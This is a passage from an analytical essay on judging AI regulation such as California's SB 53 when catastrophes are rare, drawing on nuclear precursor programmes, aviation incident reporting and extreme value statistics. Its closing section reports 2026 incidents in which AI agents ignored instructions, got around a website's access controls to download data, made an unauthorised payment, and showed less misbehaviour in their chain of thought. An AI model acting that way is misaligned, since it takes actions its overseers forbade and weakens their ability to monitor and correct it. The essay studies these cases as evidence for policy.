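They also question motives. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research before anyone acted, and Casper and colleagues note that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen signatories had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. That is a reason to check the argument closely, but it could still be right. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* shares the suspicion of corporate influence but accepts that the tobacco analogy has limits, since some AI leaders draw attention to the risks of their own companies' technology.

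The two groups disagree less about policy than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing rules on what developers may do with AI systems, but not rules on documentation and reporting, because those rules produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency and a system for reporting harmful events. In July 2025 Bommasani's group of seventeen, joined by three others, recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, gave tobacco as an example, and this time listed their industry ties. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, relies heavily on disclosure, so a demand for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy does not obviously count against the law.

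The argument from measurability is sound, but it cannot show how large the neglected risks are. Casper and colleagues also dismiss one cost without measuring it, much as their opponents dismiss the risks. They call the danger of burdening some companies with unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the list of possible harms from AI, without estimating either. They may be right about the paperwork, but a critic who expects reporting duties to grow into heavier regulation has no reason to accept the comparison. They answer that lawmakers would go further only if the information persuaded them to, which assumes that legislatures respond well to information.

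### What missing evidence can show

Some costs are as hard to see as any benefit. Joel Waldfogel, a co-author of the app study, says in Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* that the mass exit of apps "seems like a big deal, but really isn't". The apps that nobody launched may matter far more, but they are "hard to see". One in eleven of the German developers in the study's survey said they had decided against launching an app they had already developed, but no survey can reach people who never thought of developing one. An AI law could similarly discourage a useful model that nobody will know about. Supporters of regulation therefore can't assume that only benefits are missing from the record.

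A benefit may also be missing from the literature because it doesn't exist. How much weight to give this possibility depends on how likely a search was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a rule has a real benefit and that it has none. A researcher then carries out a study that would detect a real benefit 80 percent of the time and report a false one 5 percent of the time, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the benefit is real falls to

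(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

If the study had only a 10 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, the answer would be 0.49, compared with 0.5 if nobody had looked.

Breach-notification laws are closer to the first case. Researchers who compared US states as they adopted such laws between 2003 and 2018 found no decrease in breaches or, over the longer term, in misuse of the data, and their estimates were fairly precise. This is evidence against the laws, and it fits badly with the reductions in identity theft that CNIL relied on. Most other benefits of the GDPR are closer to the last case. The lack of findings would be stronger evidence against them if people with a strong motive to find benefits had searched hard and failed. CNIL has that motive, but in 2025 it still described its work as exploratory and asked others to join in.

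Missing evidence therefore supports neither side. Researchers could narrow the gap for privacy law by counting cases of tracking and data theft, which happen every day, but they can't count AI catastrophes in the same way.

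## Why rare and irreversible outcomes leave nothing to average

Suppose ten frontier developers operate for four years and none of them causes a catastrophe. The record contains 40 developer-years and no events, so the observed rate is zero. The true risk could still be above zero, but the record makes some very high risks hard to believe.

### What a clean record rules out

If every developer-year carries the same independent risk p, the probability of no catastrophe in n developer-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p that gives a clean record only a 5 percent chance:

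(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 40 developer-years without a catastrophe put an upper bound of 7.5 percent on each developer's annual risk, at 95 percent confidence. Without the approximation, the bound is 7.2 percent. That rules out very little. If all ten developers ran a risk of 7.2 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be 53 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or three centuries with ten developers.

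The rule is more useful in medicine, where researchers can observe many patients. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a painkiller study, planned to enroll 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, researchers could have been 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events do not prove a treatment harmless, and advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked. People would notice an AI catastrophe with fifty casualties, but they might not find out that a model had contributed to it. Developers also copy one another's techniques, so their risks are not independent, and 40 developer-years probably contain less information than the rule assumes.

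### How many catastrophes a comparison needs

A bound on the risk is not yet an estimate of what a law does to it. Suppose a law halves each developer's yearly risk, from p₀ = 1 in 1,000 to p₁ = 1 in 2,000, and a researcher wants to detect this by comparing regulated with unregulated developers. The usual approximation for the number of developer-years needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

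The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these risks,

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0015 / 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000

With five developers in each group, the study would last 9,400 years and would have to record about 47 catastrophes among the unregulated developers and 24 among the regulated ones. A lower risk would make the study longer without reducing the number of catastrophes it needs, because n is about 47/p₀ for any small risk that a law cuts in half.

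The same formula shows why the GDPR's drawbacks were so much easier to detect. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions had a quarterly exit rate of 29.7 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for apps that asked for none. About 135 apps in each group would be enough to detect that gap, and Janßen and colleagues had millions.

### What ten quiet years are worth

Someone might hope to learn from the quiet years directly, without a comparison group. Suppose a critic and a supporter agree that the yearly risk of a catastrophe was 1 percent before a law, and they think it equally likely that the law halved the risk and that it did nothing. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The probability of that is

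0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951 if the law halved the risk

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 if it did nothing

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the law worked rises from 50 percent to 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.904), or about 51 percent. It would take about 585 years without a catastrophe to reach 95 percent. A catastrophe wouldn't settle the question either. One in the first year would be only twice as likely if the law had done nothing as if it had halved the risk, so there would still be a one-in-three chance that the law had worked.

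Quiet years are much better evidence against high risks. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.5 percent or 20 percent. Ten quiet years would have a probability of only 0.107 at the higher risk, so someone who began undecided between the two should end up 90 percent confident in the lower one. The record can therefore count against predictions of catastrophe within a few years. It can do almost nothing to confirm or refute the more modest claim that a law cuts a 1 percent risk in half, which is awkward for the claim's supporters as well as its critics.

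### Disasters without a comparison group

The calculations so far have assumed that disasters strike regulated and unregulated groups separately. A global disaster strikes both, so subtracting one group's outcome from the other's cancels its effect. If each region loses 5 percent of its output, the estimate is zero, as it would be if no disaster had happened. The benefit of a California rule that prevented the disaster would cancel too, because people in Texas and France would gain as much as Californians.

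A researcher could count catastrophes by where they started instead of where they did damage. That would restore a comparison between regulated and unregulated developers, but with a handful of companies and at most a few events, the study would have almost no statistical power. The comparison also assumes that the law changes only the regulated developers' behaviour. An unregulated developer may copy a safety practice that the law made standard, or attract the riskier projects.

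People who study war face the same difficulty, because they can't compare our history with one in which the Second World War didn't happen. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, treated the whole world as one system and compared its history with simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes. He used 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths. Large wars began about once every 6 years before 1940 and about once every 13 years afterwards. Many people see the second period as a "long peace" with a real cause, such as a change in international relations.

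That may be right, but 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it could be distinguished from chance by conventional statistical standards. He does think the record counts against a dramatic change in the risk. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar view after studying 565 conflicts since the first century. Conflicts with more than 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, so Cirillo and Taleb think sixty years without one is not evidence for or against a lasting decline.

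### When the evidence comes too late

Wars and industrial accidents at least leave people who can learn from them. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), a statistical study of 174 nuclear accidents, gives several examples. After the Windscale accident in 1957, engineers adopted the principle of putting several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. After Three Mile Island in 1979, operators began training on full simulators of their own control rooms. Costly accidents per reactor fell considerably from the 1970s on.

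This kind of learning fails when the outcome is irreversible. The average recorded loss is zero until the outcome occurs, and by then the decision that the observation could have improved has already been made. A legislature that waits to act until it can measure how often the outcome occurs would therefore act only after the event it wants to prevent.

How far this applies to SB 53 depends on the catastrophe. After a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property, California could tighten the law the following year, so trial and error is expensive but possible. It isn't possible for outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for the outcomes whose probability is most in dispute, and supporters can't apply it equally to every harm the statute covers.

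### The anthropic shadow

An outcome that leaves no observers cannot appear in anybody's records. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on observed frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of such events. An anthropic shadow is the part of possible history hidden because nobody would have survived to see it.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had illustrated the idea with a toy model. Let P be the probability that an enormous volcanic eruption occurs in some past period, and Q the probability that humans survive it. Given that humans exist today, the probability that an eruption occurred is

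PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The true risk is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors would expect to find in their geological record. If nobody can survive an eruption, Q is zero and the survivors will find no eruptions, however high P is. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes a similar argument about the nearly 4 billion years that life has lasted on Earth.

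Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because survival is evidence about P. To illustrate his argument with an invented record, suppose the survivors know that Q is 0.1, find one eruption in eleven periods, and want to know whether P is 1/2 or 1/11.

- Among histories without a fatal eruption, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if P is 1/2. This is the effect that Ćirković described.
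- A history without a fatal eruption is itself about 281 times as likely if P is 1/11, since frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone.

The combined evidence favours 1/11, the observed frequency, by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1. Thomas concludes that a long record is about as reliable for deadly eruptions as for coin flips. Using the first effect without the second neglects the base rate, like a doctor who considers a test result but forgets how common the disease is.

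His argument depends on a disputed assumption about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. He holds that people should match their beliefs to the known chances as usual, even when the outcome affects how many people ever live, and he expects some philosophers to disagree. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the naive estimate is probably fine, though its writer admits there is a high chance they missed something.

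Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, but the dispute hardly matters for AI. Almost everyone would survive a catastrophe that just met California's definition, so there would be people left to record it. For human extinction, Thomas's argument only lets us use ordinary statistics, and ten years of survival would put the upper bound on the yearly risk at about 26 percent. The much longer record of human survival doesn't help us bound the risk from AI. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to bound natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, and excludes human-made ones.

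### Averages taken before the worst event

A researcher who has plenty of harms to count can still get the wrong average. Suppose a technology causes $1 million of damage in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The true mean is

0.99 × $1 million + 0.01 × $1,000 million = $10.99 million a year

Ten years of data have a 90 percent chance of containing no bad year, in which case the sample mean is $1 million. If they include one bad year, the sample mean is about $101 million. The sample mean is unbiased because these errors balance over all possible decades. But most decades give an answer that is far too low, and anyone who calculates the mean before the first bad year will get one of these low answers.

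Even a much larger sample may have the same problem if the distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total damage from the 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 that Wheatley and colleagues recorded. If the total damage is 100 units and Fukushima accounts for 60, the mean is 40/173, or 0.23, without Fukushima and 100/174, or 0.57, with it. Including Fukushima makes the mean about two and a half times as large.

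Cirillo and Taleb tried to estimate how far the average in the record of wars falls below the true mean. Their data looked like a distribution with an infinite mean, but the true mean must be finite because no war can kill more people than are alive. They converted casualties to a scale with no upper limit, fitted a curve to the largest wars, and converted it back so that it stopped at the world's population. For conflicts with over 145,000 casualties, adjusted to today's population, the sample mean was 17.7 million and the mean of the fitted curve was 36.9 million. With other cut-offs, the fitted mean was 1.9 to 2.9 times the sample mean.

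The correction is plausible, but it relies on wars that nobody has observed. The deadliest conflict in their data killed 19 percent of the people alive at the time, so the upper part of the curve describes wars worse than any in two thousand years. Weitzman (2007) notes in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* that the rarer an event is, the less certain any estimate of its probability is.

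### Extrapolating from smaller harms

Cirillo and Taleb's method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of very large events from the pattern of fairly large ones. It is the best answer to the claim that rare disasters leave nothing to work with, because medium-sized harms do recur. For a wide range of distributions, if u is a high enough threshold, the chance that an event above u exceeds it by more than w is approximately

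(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail thins out. If ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ, and if α is 1 or less the mean is infinite. A researcher estimates both parameters from the events above the threshold and can then calculate probabilities for events larger than any on record.

This works well in some cases. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* analysed weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 1979–2011 and estimated a 3 percent chance each year that the death rate would pass the highest level observed. The estimate is based on roughly 1,700 weeks of data and extrapolates only slightly beyond them.

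Estimating the risk of extreme nuclear accidents requires more extrapolation. Wheatley and colleagues found that a simple power law, with α between 0.5 and 0.6, fits accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million. The chance that such an accident costs more than x million dollars is then (20/x)^α, which gives 10 to 14 percent for $1 billion and 0.6 to 1.4 percent for $100 billion. The researchers expect about one accident above $20 million a year, so a billion-dollar accident should occur about every seven to ten years. The high estimate is 1.5 times the low one at $1 billion and 2.3 times at $100 billion, so a small uncertainty about α matters more the further one extrapolates.

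Even a rough extrapolation from past accidents can show that another estimate is worse. Engineers usually assess reactors by listing the ways a plant could fail and assigning a probability to each. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), this method underestimated the frequency of nuclear events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Specialists reply that the method itself may be sound, since many of these assessments covered only normal operation or faults inside the plant, but the accident record still revealed a gap that the engineers' calculations had not.

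In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold and never exceeded 12, so the data did not fit the standard theory, which assumes a constant rate and many events each year. Using a method that let the rate vary, the researchers estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should now occur about once in 400 years, compared with once in 235 years under the constant-rate method. They left out later epidemics, partly because modern treatments had changed how epidemics end.

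The shape of the tail can be uncertain too. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, concluded from 72 epidemics over 2,500 years that deaths are extremely fat-tailed. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed their data and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits them about as well. He also could not distinguish simulated log-normal samples from the real one. The two distributions nearly agree over most of the observed range but give very different predictions for epidemics larger than any so far, so only more extreme epidemics could show which is right.

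Extrapolation is therefore reasonable when the same process produces the medium-sized and the extreme events, many events exceed the threshold, and the process is stable or changes in a way researchers can model. It also helps if the event of interest is not much larger than the largest one observed.

### Why a new technology strains the method

Nuclear power met these conditions poorly while it was new. Before 1980, accidents that caused more than $20 million in damage had a median loss of $283 million and a thin tail, meaning that very large losses were extremely unlikely. After 1980, the median fell to $77 million but the tail became much fatter. A curve fitted in 1979 would have been based on 44 accidents, more than anyone is likely to have for AI catastrophes, and would still have badly underestimated the chance of an accident like Fukushima.

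Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety measures after Three Mile Island may have prevented many small accidents without ruling out occasional huge ones. More complete reporting of small accidents could also have lowered the median. Some nuclear experts say the risk is unknowable, because engineers change the plants after each accident and no two accidents happen to the same technology. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers have the same problem with customers who learn from their mistakes, and still find stable patterns. That reply is fair for an industry with decades of accidents, but their own data contain a break that nobody could have estimated before it happened.

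AI changes faster than reactors do. Kolt argues in a law review article that new abilities and new harms can both appear suddenly as developers build larger models. If a model can't yet give expert help with a biological weapon, the record of its smaller harms contains nothing about that danger. A curve fitted to losses from chatbot errors or automated fraud would describe only those kinds of loss, and the next model might introduce a new kind.

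Extreme value theory does work for some narrower questions about AI. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict rare misbehaviour that a small test would miss. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries, while users send billions. For each test query, they estimated the probability, however small, that the model would misbehave, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

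They assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same distribution. That can hold for one model over a short period, but a new model needs a new forecast, and people who want to misuse a model can change their approach when the first one fails. The forecast also covers only the model's output, which is several steps away from fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe also requires knowing how often misbehaviour gets through each step. The likeliest source of that data is precursor events that got through some steps and then stopped.

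## Precursor events and near misses as substitute evidence

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, but the reactor core survived. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. A count of nuclear disasters would leave out the 1977 event, although studying it could have taught people something about the danger. It was a precursor event, one that completes part of the sequence leading to a disaster and then stops. A near miss is a precursor event that came close to serious harm before a last safeguard or luck stopped it. Precursors are much more common than disasters, so safety engineers use them to estimate how often to expect disasters.

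### From precursors to a disaster rate

The method multiplies the frequency of each type of precursor by the probability that such an event becomes a disaster, then adds up the results:

disaster frequency = Σ fᵢ × P(disaster | precursor i)

Here fᵢ is the yearly number of precursors of type i, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a company owns several fuel depots, and every explosion has to begin with a tank overflow, a vapour leak or a small fire beside a tank.

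| Precursor | Events per year | Chance that one leads to an explosion | Explosions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank overflow | 40 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00004 |
| Vapour leak | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 |
| Fire beside a tank | 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 0.001 |
| Total | 45.5 | | 0.00154 |

The company can calculate that it should expect an explosion about once in 650 years, even if it has never had one. But it needs a way to estimate the probabilities in the third column. For the fires, suppose the sprinklers fail in one test out of 20 and the fire crew arrives too late in one drill out of 25. If an explosion requires both failures, the probability that a fire causes one is 1/20 × 1/25, or 1/500.

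This assumes that the two failures are independent. If the power cut that stops the sprinklers also locks the gate, the crew will be late whenever the sprinklers fail. The probability is then 1 in 20, and the company should expect an explosion about once in 39 years. The sum will also be too low if the list omits a type of precursor, and too high if the company counts the same event as both a fire and a leak.

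Fires make up about 1 percent of the precursors in the table and 65 percent of the risk. A safety rule that halved the overflows would cut the number of precursors by 44 percent but the risk by only 1.3 percent.

### How nuclear regulators score an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied this idea to reactors since the summer of 1979, when it started the Accident Sequence Precursor Program after the Three Mile Island accident. A committee had recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors as they appeared (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports that plants had filed and found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979.

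The disaster here is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats badly. For an event such as a power failure, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that core damage follows given what actually went wrong. They take a risk model of the plant, mark everything that failed in the event as failed, and calculate the chance that enough of the remaining equipment and operator actions would fail too. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a probability of 4 in a million for a July 2024 event in which a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power.

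A broken part can also raise the risk while nothing else goes wrong. In that case the analysts calculate the added probability of core damage over the time the part was out of action, which is roughly

added probability = (yearly risk with the part broken − normal yearly risk) × years broken

If a plant's normal risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and a broken backup generator raises it to 5 in 100,000 a year, three months without the generator add a quarter of the difference, or 1 in 100,000.

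An event normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines an "important" precursor as one that scores at least 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" precursor as one that scores at least 1 in 1,000. Some plants have a higher threshold for events such as reactor shutdowns, which screens out routine ones. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

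The latest significant precursor dates from 2002. The highest score on the NRC's list is a 40 percent chance of core damage, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle had set fire to cables that controlled safety systems. The scores for that fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, which scored 30 percent, add up to more than the scores for all the other significant precursors combined.

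Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of the events more closely and identified ten precursors, one of them from an inspection rather than a report. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten years since the programme began. Only two of the 74 were important precursors, and they account for about 65 percent of the risk. By contrast, the NRC (1998) counted an average of five such events a year over the previous decade.

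The NRC also judges itself by these numbers. Its performance measures in the mid-2000s allowed at most one significant precursor a year, and later none. They also allowed no statistically significant worsening in the industry's safety trends. For 2015 to 2024, Hunter found no significant trend in the overall rate of precursors and concluded that the agency's oversight remains effective. The drop since the 1990s is encouraging, but the flat rate over the last decade is weak evidence about oversight, because the rate might be just as flat if oversight made no difference. Failures of emergency diesel generators may be a growing problem. They produced 16 precursors in the last three years, which ties the record from 1990 to 1992.

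### How far to trust the estimates

Adding up the scores gives an estimate of how often core damage happens:

core damage frequency ≈ (sum of the scores) / (reactor-years of operation)

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach. Worldwide, there had been five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 3,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That count alone gives little evidence of whether reactors have become safer. By including precursors, the paper estimated that the risk at US plants fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island. This result supports the industry's current estimates of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

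NRC analysts had seen part of this drop early. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979 and 1.6 in 10,000 for 1980 and 1981. The number of precursors had risen from about 15 to 29 a year as more plants opened, but the events were less dangerous. Sattison attributes the lower risk partly to more reliable systems and added protective features, at a time when regulators were requiring many changes. A count of accidents could not have shown this drop by 1981. Supporters of AI regulation would like an early measurement of how new safety requirements changed the risk of a disaster. These estimates come close, but they provide only a before-and-after comparison because no group of American plants was exempt from the new requirements.

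The scores are also only partly based on observation, because the probability that an event would have gone further comes from a model. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30 percent of US precursors from 2000 to 2010. This is a good argument for studying precursors, since they reveal sequences that nobody had thought of, but it is also a reason to be careful with scores that come from the same models.

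The sum can count the same accident twice. Suppose core damage requires both a power failure and a broken generator. An analyst counts that accident once by adding the chance of a broken generator for each power failure, and again by adding the chance of a power failure for each broken generator. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three alternatives for 1990 to 1993. The comparison can show how much the methods disagree, but it cannot show which is closest because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody knows the true frequency.

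### What made pilots report

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but no system existed for telling other airlines, according to a NASA (2021) presentation. Accounts differ on whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also knew. AOPA, a pilots' association, says United had reported the incident but the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

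According to General Aviation News (2012), the FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975 and received no reports. Pilots were not going to tell their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports because NASA was a research organisation with no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of crimes and accidents. People who file within ten days can also get limited immunity from penalties. By 2017 the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued about 6,350 safety alerts, according to NASA (2017).

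A system like this finds hazards well but measures them poorly. The FAA warns that people report only a portion of incidents and that some may file mainly to reduce their own culpability. If the number of reports doubled, nobody could tell from that alone whether flying had become more dangerous. Nuclear regulators have less trouble with reporting because they keep permanent inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties. Sattison calls the plants' compliance with reporting rules "virtually absolute".

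### Judging a rule by its precursors

Since precursors are common, a researcher can compare their rates much sooner than the rates of disasters. Suppose each unregulated AI developer has four serious incidents a year and a law would reduce this to two. For counts like these, a study with 80 percent power needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 + 2) / (4 − 2)² ≈ 12

developer-years in each group. With five developers per group, that takes about two years and four months, against 9,400 years for the catastrophe with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. (It would take longer if incidents came in clusters, for example because one faulty model caused ten of them.) Difference-in-differences also becomes usable again because each incident, unlike a global disaster, happens at a particular company.

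As with data breaches under the GDPR, the comparison goes wrong if the law changes what companies record. Suppose regulated and unregulated developers both record 20 incidents per million hours of use before a law, and afterwards the regulated ones record 24 and the others still 20. The estimated effect is

(24 − 20) − (20 − 20) = +4

which makes the law look harmful. But if the law raised the share of incidents that regulated developers report from 40 to 60 percent, while the others stayed at 40 percent, the true rates are 50 before and 40 after for the regulated developers, and 50 both times for the others:

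(40 − 50) − (50 − 50) = −10

Auditors could estimate the share of incidents each company reports by searching a random sample of its logs for incidents and checking how many the company had reported. Without an estimate like this, a researcher can't tell a change in safety from a change in reporting.

Changing the definition of a precursor has the same effect. When the nuclear programme introduced its threshold of 1 in a million, starting with the 1987 events, it reduced that year's count from 63 precursors to 33. The programme's methods and criteria had changed so often that Sattison warned against using its reports to infer overall trends in risk.

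Companies can also deliberately lower the number of incidents they record. If regulators or newspapers punish a company for each recorded incident, it can classify doubtful cases as non-incidents, look less hard for incidents, or make life unpleasant for employees who report them. Anyone designing a rule therefore faces a tradeoff, because the count is most useful for judging companies when it has consequences, but those consequences also give companies a reason to distort it.

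### Small accidents and large ones

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing the small accidents at the base would also prevent the deaths at the top.

Critics object that small and large accidents often have different causes. The personal injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery had been improving before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had wrongly treated its injury rate as a sign that the refining process was safe. The nuclear accident data also support this objection, since the median accident became smaller after Three Mile Island while the tail of the distribution became fatter.

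Heinrich's defenders can reply that bad maintenance and tired staff cause accidents of every size, which is often true but doesn't justify a fixed ratio. The critics are right about totals that mix unrelated events, but their argument is weaker against the precursor method, which weights each event by its conditional probability of leading to a catastrophe. A slip on a wet floor, unlike a stuck relief valve, is not part of the path to an explosion or meltdown, so its conditional probability is close to zero and it adds almost nothing to the sum. Similarly, a fall in the number of rude or mistaken chatbot answers is weak evidence about catastrophic AI risk, even if there are millions of answers to count.

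### When a near miss looks like a success

People often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to evaluate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar weather were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

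The two space shuttle disasters followed this pattern. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before a seal failed in 1986 and Challenger broke apart. Pieces of insulating foam had struck the shuttle on many flights before one made a hole in Columbia's wing in 2003. In both cases the earlier crews had come home safely, and managers had gradually accepted the damage as normal.

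A near miss can be reasonable grounds for some reassurance. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that the last safeguard fails half the time and that it fails one time in ten, so their average estimate is 30 percent. After it works once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is the better safeguard to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64 percent, and the average estimate falls to about 24 percent. But the last safeguard was needed only because everything before it had failed. If the engineers had expected that to happen once in ten years and now discover a fault that causes it every year, their estimate of the disaster rate rises eightfold, from 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 a year to 1 × 0.24 = 0.24 a year. Managers who think only about the safeguard that worked will become more confident even though the estimated risk has risen.

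### AI incidents in 2026

OpenAI set up a public page of incidents after its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases in which a model had ignored instructions or done things its developers had not authorised, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model made a payment during testing from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. SB 53 lists evading a developer's control among its routes to catastrophe, so it is reasonable to treat such cases as precursors, although they fell far short of fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

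OpenAI did not name the government website. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Those judgements are compatible if he was thinking of what an agent might do next time. The hospital-bed case also happened in June, so the two accounts may well describe the same event, but a researcher can't be sure whether to count one incident or two.

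The total varies enormously with what one counts. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, but it had already notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, though many of those may be trivial. The published cases could also be unrepresentative, because OpenAI disclosed them voluntarily and, according to a watchdog quoted by Fortune (2026), American transparency laws would not have covered such events.

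Incident dates can also mislead. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. A plot made in July would have shown relatively few incidents in those months, while a plot by publication date would have shown a surge in the autumn. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, which could raise later counts without any change in the models.

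A fall in recorded incidents could also mislead, because developers may record fewer when misbehaviour is harder to see, even if their models behave no better. In the hospital and wallet cases, OpenAI learned that the model had questioned whether its conduct was ethical or allowed by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. According to Fortune, OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found that the chain of thought now reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

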